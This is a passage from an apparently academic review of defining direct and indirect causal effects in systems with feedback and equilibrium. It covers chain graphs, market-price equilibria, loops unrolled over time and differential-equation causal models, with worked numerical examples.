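*Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) answers such questions by assuming that the process really is a Gibbs sampler. An intervention fixes one variable, and the sampler keeps redrawing the others by the same rules. The result is the ordinary conditional distribution of the others given the fixed value. *Causal Inference from Graphical Models* (Lauritzen, 2013) gives the same rule for undirected graphs. In the vaccine example, keeping unvaccinated families' children healthy would lower the mothers' infection rate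 from 38.5% to 20%, the same rate as among those mothers whose children happen to be healthy.

Within a block, intervening and observing give the same result, which is a strong assumption about a feedback loop. Teh and colleagues point out that the result of an intervention depends on the process behind the equilibrium, and that without the Gibbs assumption there may be no equilibrium after the intervention. They chose the Gibbs sampler partly because it lets them represent interventions by changing only the graph.

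Green (2001), in *Contribution to discussion of paper by Lauritzen and Richardson*, examined when setting a variable and conditioning on it agree. In all of Lauritzen and Richardson's examples where they agree, the process seemed to be reversible, meaning that it looks statistically the same when run backwards. Green showed that reversibility is not enough. For variables that change continuously under random disturbances, the disturbances to different variables must also be independent. If all variables instead change together in discrete rounds, setting and conditioning agree only when no variable influences another.

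In the running example, three processes with the same coefficients give the same average response to workload, with a total effect of 0.933 on anxiety. In all three, setting insomnia one unit higher raises anxiety by 0.8, and an experiment with separate components of workload would give a direct effect of 0.667 and an indirect effect of 0.267. In the first process, the noise stays fixed while the loop settles, and the two noise terms are independent with equal variance. In the second, fresh independent noise arrives in every round and both variables update together. In the third, the variables adjust continuously at equal rates under independent disturbances, and the disturbances to anxiety have 1.6 times the variance of those to insomnia, the ratio that makes the process reversible. All noise is normally distributed.

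| Process | Difference in anxiety per unit of insomnia, at equal workload | Direct effect from the symmetric formula | Indirect effect from the symmetric formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed noise | 1.04 | 1.367 | −0.433 |
| Fresh noise in rounds | 0 | 0.933 | 0 |
| Continuous and reversible | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.267 |

The symmetric formula is correct only for the third process. For the first, it gives the indirect effect the wrong sign. Among people with equal anxiety, those with more work sleep slightly better, because their workload explains some of the anxiety that would otherwise suggest poor sleep. Under the formula, this association counts as workload directly reducing insomnia.

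Testing the odds-ratio restriction would not reveal the error. In all three processes, workload shifts the averages but leaves the association between insomnia and anxiety unchanged, so the data satisfy the restriction exactly. An analyst who uses the formula needs evidence about the process itself, or a trial that separates the components.

### Feedback that a chain graph misses

An undirected link cannot in general be read as a pair of opposite arrows, as Peña (2018) explains in *Unifying Gaussian LWF and AMP Chain Graphs to Model Interference*. Peña gives an example of a relationship that chain graphs with such links cannot express. Suppose that a gene makes a mother's disease less severe without changing how much virus she carries, so it protects her but not her child. In a chain graph with an undirected link between the severity of the mother's disease and the severity of her child's,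 anything that affects the first also affects the second. Peña adds a second kind of arrow for causes that affect only one member of the block, and works out the resulting model for normally distributed variables.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Lee (2018) reply most directly to such limits in *Causal inference, social networks, and chain graphs*. They accept that a chain graph generally cannot represent contagion that unfolds over time. The opinions of two people with a common friend remain associated through the friend's earlier opinions, even if we know what the friend thinks now. But a chain graph without a link between the two people implies that their opinions are independent once we know the friend's current opinion.

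Ogburn and colleagues argue that the error may be small. They conjecture that a chain graph is a good approximation if outcomes change slowly, influence between each pair of people is symmetric, and there is contagion but no direct interference. They generated 1,000 sets of outcomes on each of ten random networks of nine people, then tested the independences that the chain graph implies. They rejected these at close to the 5% rate expected by chance, which suggests that the violations were too small to detect in samples of that size. The simulations did not examine whether a decomposition into direct and indirect effects would be accurate. Their conditions also appear to exclude the infectiousness component of a vaccine's effect, because they describe direct interference as an effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome, and the infectiousness component is an effect of this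 kind.

Ogburn and colleagues also apply a chain graph to 893 cases that the same nine justices of the US Supreme Court decided between 1994 and 2004. The justices discuss each case for weeks or months under pressure to agree, so an equilibrium of opinion is plausible. Ogburn and colleagues had no access to these discussions, so they could not model how opinions developed over time. The estimated probability of a unanimous conservative decision is 33% in cases about judicial power and 20% in other cases, a difference of 13 percentage points with a standard error of 3. The probability of a unanimous liberal decision hardly differs, at 16% and 17%. These are total effects of the subject of a case, which acts on all nine justices at once. The analysis is presented as an illustration of the method, and it does not separate the direct effect on each justice from the effect that passes through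 the other justices.

Later work keeps the equilibrium interpretation but relaxes other assumptions. *Network Causal Effect Estimation In Graphical Models Of Contagion And Latent Confounding* (2024), for example, allows hidden common causes as well as symmetric links between people.

### Effects through a market price

Economists have defined direct and indirect effects for another kind of equilibrium, in which people affect one another only through prices. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) considers a large market where some participants receive a treatment, such as a subsidy. Each person's outcome depends on their own treatment and on the market price, which balances supply and demand. The direct effect is the average change in a person's outcome from their own treatment. The indirect effect is the total change in everyone else's outcomes when one person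 is treated, averaged over the choice of that person.

As the market grows, both effects approach simple formulas. Let y(w, p) be the average outcome and z(w, p) the average excess demand (demand minus supply) of people with treatment w at price p, and let p* be the equilibrium price. For a single good,

Direct effect = y(1, p*) − y(0, p*)

Indirect effect = −(effect of price on outcomes) × [z(1, p*) − z(0, p*)] / (effect of price on excess demand).

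The direct effect is the effect of treatment on outcomes when the price is held at its equilibrium value. The indirect effect is the change in outcomes that occurs because extra treatment moves the equilibrium price.

Suppose buyers without a coupon each demand 12 − p units of a good at price p. A coupon halves the price a buyer pays, so buyers with one each demand 12 − p/2. Sellers receive the full price and supply p units per buyer. The outcome is the number of units a person buys.

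| Share of buyers with a coupon | Price | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0% | 6.00 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 6.86 | 3.43 | −1.47 | 1.96 |
| Close to 100% | 8.00 | 4.00 | −1.33 | 2.67 |

The sum is the rate at which average purchases rise as the share of people with a coupon increases. It does not equal the full effect of giving everyone a coupon, which is 2 units per person, because each person buys 6 units when no one has a coupon and 8 when everyone does. Munro and colleagues describe the sum as a first-order approximation to this global effect.

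An ordinary randomized trial estimates the direct effect, because people with and without a coupon face the same price. If half of the buyers in the example received coupons, the trial would show a difference of 3.43 units, more than the 2 units that a universal coupon would produce. The usual confidence intervals would generally be wrong, because chance movements in the price affect everyone's outcomes together. Munro and colleagues propose estimating the indirect effect by adding small random fees or discounts to the trial, which show how demand and outcomes respond to price.

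Their direct effect is closest to the mediator-held definition, with the price as the mediator. The treatment-edge definition would count the whole effect of the coupon as direct, because the coupon acts on buyers' demand and has no separate arrow to the price. But holding the price fixed means something different for one buyer than for the whole market. A single buyer with a coupon faces an unchanged price and buys 9 units instead of 6, which leaves the equilibrium intact. If everyone had a coupon and the price were held at 6, buyers would want 9 units each and sellers would offer only 6, so the controlled experiment on the whole market would produce a shortage.

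The definition needs exactly one equilibrium price, and Munro and colleagues assume conditions that guarantee one. With a single good, there is exactly one if some price balances the market and average excess demand is continuous and always falls as the price rises. For several goods, they require a form of contraction. They also assume that people affect one another only through prices. *Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* (2026) likewise assumes that coupons for some groups affect others only through the prices of two goods. If buyers also copied their neighbours, these formulas would miss part of the indirect effect.

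## Unrolling the loop in time

The definitions so far compare equilibria, and the process behind an equilibrium matters only in determining whether the system reaches it. Another approach starts from the process and treats a loop as shorthand for variables influencing each other over time. A path-specific effect should then refer to those influences. An unrolled model has a separate copy of each variable for each moment, so all its arrows point forward in time. It therefore contains no loops, and recursive substitution ends at the starting state.

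### Loops as approximations to a causal chain

The idea comes from economics, where models often consist of equations that must all hold at once. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, asked what it means to interpret a coefficient in such a model causally. They answered that a model with a loop either approximates an underlying causal chain or describes the chain's equilibrium. Strotz (1960), in *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, therefore treated replacing a short delay with no delay as a mistake in the model, and studied how much it affects estimation. *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations* (1963) presents a counterexample to this view, a model whose equations are causal even though its variables have no one-way order.

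Fisher (1967), in *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models*, derived a test from the averaging construction described earlier. The averages must come to satisfy the loop equations as the delays shrink to zero. For a linear model in which every influence takes one short step, this requires that no eigenvalue of the coefficient matrix B is larger than 1 in size and that none equals 1. (An eigenvalue of −1 is allowed, because the swings it produces cancel in the average.)

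The running example passes the test, but the variant with a loop gain of −1.2 fails, although it can settle under gradual adjustment. Fisher knew that a model can fail the test and still be the limit of some process with unequal delays. But relying on this means treating short delays as negligible only if they are unequal in certain ways, which Fisher called "a possible position, but not a comfortable one".

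Fisher also applied the test to every smaller model formed by deleting some equations and treating their variables as given. Node interventions produce these smaller models. The test does not cover removing a single arrow, so the earlier model with V₁ to V₄ passes it, as do all its smaller versions, yet holding the arrow from V₄ to V₁ fixed leaves the model with no equilibrium.

### The running example in rounds

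With a delay of one round on each arrow in the loop, the equations for insomnia M and anxiety Y become

Mₜ = 0.2X + 0.5Yₜ₋₁

Yₜ = 0.4X + 0.8Mₜ₋₁

where X is workload and t is the round. As before, everything starts at zero, the noise stays at zero, and workload rises to 1. Anxiety in round 3 is then

Y₃ = 0.4 + 0.8M₂ = 0.4 + 0.8(0.2 + 0.5Y₁) = 0.4 + 0.8(0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.72.

The nesting that had no innermost term in the original model now stops at Y₁, which depends only on workload and the starting state.

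The three definitions of a direct or indirect effect become different interventions on this one process. The table gives anxiety under each of them.

| Round | Nothing held | Insomnia held at 0 | Arrow X → M held at 0 | Arrow Y → M held at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.784 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
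| 5 | 0.848 | 0.400 | 0.624 | 0.560 |
| Limit | 0.933 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.560 |

Holding insomnia at its reference value in every round gives the mediator-held direct effect of 0.4. Holding only the arrow from workload to insomnia gives the treatment-edge direct effect, which is also 0.4 for the first two rounds but rises to 0.667 from the third, as anxiety begins to disturb sleep. Holding the return arrow leaves the two simple paths, whose effects add up to 0.56, the total effect in round 2.

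Unrolling also removes an obstacle to applying Pearl's general definition. In the original model, no choice of active arrows gave the mediator-held indirect effect of 0.533, because anxiety would have had to take two values at once. In the unrolled model, the anxiety that disturbs sleep and the anxiety measured later are separate variables. Suppose workload has its baseline value only on the last copy of its arrow to anxiety, which acts in the round when anxiety is measured. In the long run, anxiety in that round is then 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.533.

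If workload instead has its baseline value on every copy of that arrow, anxiety approaches 0.267, the treatment-edge indirect effect. Other choices give values in between, such as 0.373 for the last three copies and 0.309 for the last five. Unrolling turns the single arrow from workload to anxiety into a long series of arrows, so "the effect that avoids this arrow" is ambiguous unless we specify which copies to avoid.

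### What an unrolled model must specify

The length of a time step affects which influences count as direct. Suppose that insomnia and anxiety change continuously, each moving towards the value its structural equation gives, at a rate equal to the remaining gap:

dM/dt = −M + 0.2X + 0.5Y

dY/dt = −Y + 0.4X + 0.8M

Without the term 0.4X, workload affects anxiety only through insomnia. If an analyst models this process in steps of one time unit, a unit of workload during a step raises anxiety at the end of the step by 0.044, even among people who began the step with the same insomnia and anxiety. The analyst therefore has to include an arrow from workload to anxiety. This arrow represents influence that passed through insomnia between two measurements, although it looks like a direct effect.

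Continuous time also has no last copy of an arrow. With the term 0.4X restored, suppose the system has settled with workload at 1, and we then return the arrow from workload to anxiety to its baseline value for a final stretch before measurement. As this stretch gets longer, measured anxiety falls smoothly from 0.933 towards 0.267. The value 0.533, which the round-by-round model produced from a single arrow, is just one of the values in between.

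The time at which we measure the outcome, called the horizon, can matter even without feedback. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Latent Growth Curves* (2021) gives formulas for direct and indirect effects that change over time. In its example, the direct effect is negative at first and stops being statistically significant between the first and second year. The indirect effect stays positive but shrinks. An older method that assumes constant effects estimates the direct effect at 0.396 and the indirect effect at 0.401, so it misses the early negative direct effect.

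An analyst must also decide how long to hold a variable or an arrow. One common choice is to hold every copy. For example, *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2023) defines the direct effect at each time as the part of the treatments' effect that goes through no copy of the mediator up to that time. Holding only one copy is a different experiment. If the round-by-round system has settled with workload at 1 and someone sets insomnia to 0 for a single round, anxiety drops from 0.933 to 0.4 in the next round. It then returns to 0.933 between dips that keep shrinking, first to 0.72 and then to 0.848.

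*Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) proposes separating these two kinds of intervention in general. Changing the state of a variable inside the process has a temporary effect, whereas changing a parameter outside it has a lasting one. For example, taking a sleeping pill once changes a state, and making the bedroom permanently quieter changes a parameter.

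### The system whose equilibrium disappeared

In the earlier model with P, Q and R, holding the arrow from P to R at its reference value left equations with no solution. The corresponding process still has a value at every moment. Suppose that each variable moves towards the value its equation gives, as insomnia and anxiety did above. In matrix form,

dx/dt = −x + Bx + u,

where x contains P, Q and R, and u contains the outside inputs, here a treatment of 1 acting on P. With the arrow held and everything starting at zero, the solution for Q is

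Q(t) = 0.25t − 0.125(1 − e⁻²ᵗ).

| Time | Total effect on Q | Effect on Q with the arrow P → R held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 1.125 |
| 20 | 0.963 | 4.875 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 24.875 |

The total effect settles at 1, but the effect with the arrow held keeps growing, by about 0.25 per time unit in the long run. The gains of the two remaining loops add up to exactly 1, so the loops sustain any earlier increase while the treatment keeps adding to it. The path-specific effect is therefore defined at every finite horizon but has no long-run value. In a real system, Q would eventually reach levels where the linear equations no longer hold.

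Specifying a horizon also makes the answer less sensitive to small errors in the coefficients. When the coefficient of Q in the equation for R was 0.49, 0.50 or 0.51, the equilibrium calculation gave 50, no solution and −50. At time 20, the same three coefficients give 4.66, 4.88 and 5.11. The processes are nearly identical at first, and they differ greatly only much later, when the first approaches 50 and the third grows ever faster. (The third process moves away from its equilibrium at −50.)

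These results depend on P, Q and R adjusting gradually. If they update in rounds instead, the system overshoots even with no arrow held. The model therefore fails Fisher's test, and the total effect of 1 is also not a long-run value.

### When equilibrium equations keep their causal meaning

A model of the equilibrium is much simpler than a model of the whole process, so it is useful to know when it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) worked this out for systems without randomness in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*. They start with one differential equation for each variable's rate of change. At equilibrium all the rates are zero, so each equation has the form 0 = f(variables).

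Once the rates are set to zero, we cannot tell from the equation 0 = −M + 0.2X + 0.5Y alone whether it came from the rate of insomnia or the rate of anxiety, so we do not know which equation to replace when someone sets insomnia. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equation with the variable whose rate it describes. They model an intervention as a pull towards a target value, which overrides everything else that affects the variable in the limit where the pull is infinitely strong. To hold the number of wolves in a region constant, for example, someone would shoot any excess and bring in new wolves to replace losses.

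They prove that the order of the two steps does not matter. Intervening on the process and then setting the rates to zero gives the same equations as setting the rates to zero and then replacing the labelled equation. The solution predicts what happens if the process under intervention is stable, in the strong sense that it approaches one equilibrium from every starting state. Turning the labelled equations into structural equations also requires each variable to settle at a single value when its direct causes are held fixed.

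The first part of this result also applies to a single arrow. If we replace P by 0 in the rate equation for R and then set the rates to zero, we get the same unsolvable equations as before. But the stability condition can fail, as it did for P, Q and R and for Y, K and S. An equilibrium calculation of a path-specific effect is therefore reliable only if the process with the arrow held is stable too.

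Some processes never settle even without an intervention. In the predator–prey model that Mooij and colleagues discuss, the numbers of rabbits and wolves rise and fall forever around an equilibrium. An intervention has an effect at each moment, but the effect need not approach a limit. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to long-run behaviour that keeps changing and to interventions that vary over time. Kalinin points to work by Boeken and Mooij that applies causal graphs to whole trajectories of processes with continual random disturbances.

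In *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, Bongers, Blom and Mooij (2018) allow random starting states and parameters and drop the requirement of a single equilibrium. Under certain convergence conditions, intervening and letting the system settle still commute, and every equilibrium the process reaches solves the static equations.

### Processes that share an equilibrium

Many processes can produce the same equilibrium equations. Mooij and colleagues note that the rate of convergence disappears from the equilibrium model. *Causal models for dynamical systems* (2020) adds that their approach does not distinguish between interventions with the same equilibrium. Raising workload overnight and raising it over a year would count as the same intervention if the final level were the same.

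How the effect divides before the system settles depends on how fast each variable adjusts. The next table shows the treatment-edge effects of workload on anxiety after two time units. Anxiety adjusts at the same rate as above, while insomnia adjusts ten times more slowly, equally fast or ten times faster.

| Speed of insomnia relative to anxiety | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Direct share |
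| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.354 | 0.017 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.105 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.456 | 0.177 | 72% |
| Equilibrium, at any of these speeds | 0.667 | 0.267 | 71% |

If insomnia develops slowly, almost all of the early effect is direct. A study that measured anxiety after two time units could report a direct share of 95% for one system and 72% for another with the same structural equations. Both results would be correct, but neither would be a good estimate of the other system's early effects.

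### Equilibria that depend on the starting state

When a system has several equilibria, the process and its starting state together can determine which one occurs. In an unrolled model of the motor with a holding contact, for example, the starting state determines which of the two solutions occurs when the button is up, so the button's total effect is no longer ambiguous.

An enzyme reaction shows that a starting state can also change how an effect divides. A substrate flows in at a constant rate and binds to free enzyme to form a complex. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product, and both events free the enzyme. With the rate constants that Bongers and colleagues use in a simulation, the free enzyme E, the complex C and the substrate S satisfy

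dE/dt = −1.1ES + 2.5C

dC/dt = 1.1ES − 2.5C

The second rate is the negative of the first, so the total amount of enzyme, E + C, stays at its starting value. At equilibrium, both equations reduce to 1.1ES = 2.5C, which does not determine that total.

Suppose the treatment raises the inflow of substrate from 0.5 to 0.8. The amount of complex at equilibrium is the inflow divided by 1.6 (the rate at which the complex releases product), so it rises from 0.3125 to 0.5. This ties up more enzyme and leaves less free to bind substrate. The table splits the effect on the substrate using the mediator-held definition, with free enzyme as the mediator.

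| Total enzyme at the start | Substrate before | Substrate after | Direct effect | Effect through free enzyme | Direct share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.033 | 2.273 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.758 | 0.253 | 0.084 | 75% |

Adding the equation E + C = total to the model would select the right equilibrium, but only if nobody intervenes on the enzyme. To hold free enzyme at its reference value, an experimenter has to add more, which changes the total. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, show that structural causal models are not flexible enough to describe such equilibria completely. They propose causal constraints models, in which each equation comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds, and derive these models from the differential equations and the starting conditions. Bongers and colleagues agree that this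 gives a more complete description in some cases, but consider the new models too flexible in general.

### The shortage of timing data

The main objection to unrolling is that estimating an unrolled model requires repeated measurements that are closer together than the delays in the loop. Bongers and colleagues point out that such data can be expensive or impossible to get. RNA sequencing, for example, measures many variables in a single cell but destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure it twice. Shpitser and colleagues also lacked detailed timing data, so they used chain graphs for vaccines and infections.

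Even frequent measurements may leave the effects uncertain. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) analyses HeartSteps I, a study in which people received suggestions to be physically active. Averaged over the study, the estimated indirect effect was 25 steps and the estimated direct effect was 72 steps, but both 95% confidence intervals included zero. When the analysis allowed the effects to change over time, the indirect effect was statistically significant at first and then declined.

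Unrolling can also turn an undefined effect into one that is defined but not identifiable. If anxiety adjusts gradually, today's anxiety affects tomorrow's both directly and through insomnia. Suppose workload rises but insomnia follows the course it would have taken without the increase. Today's anxiety must then take its value under the higher workload on the direct path and its value under the lower workload on the path through insomnia, which makes it a recanting witness.

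Researchers who have only one measurement per person can try to learn about the equilibrium instead. *Equilibrium Causal Models* (Ryan and Dablander, 2025) introduces this approach to psychology, where such cross-sectional data are common. The models simplify an underlying process within each person, may contain loops, and predict the long-term effects of interventions. In principle, researchers can estimate them from cross-sectional data, provided the measurements carry information about each person's equilibrium. In the running example, an analyst who surveyed people two rounds after their workload rose and assumed they had reached equilibrium would estimate the total effect as 0.56 instead of 0.933.

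Cross-sectional data can reveal effects that a short time series misses. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (2016) considers lasting changes that shift the level around which a person fluctuates. The usual analysis of a short series assumes that this level is constant, so it cannot show what happens when the level changes, but differences between people may show it. For example, a comparison of many people could suggest that loneliness mediates the effect of losing a spouse on depressive symptoms, whereas a few weeks of data on each person's daily fluctuations probably could not.

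The amount of timing data researchers need therefore depends on the effect. To calculate an effect at a particular time, they need to know how fast each variable adjusts. In a linear model, the size of a long-run effect does not depend on these speeds, but researchers still need to know enough about the process to tell whether the system settles.
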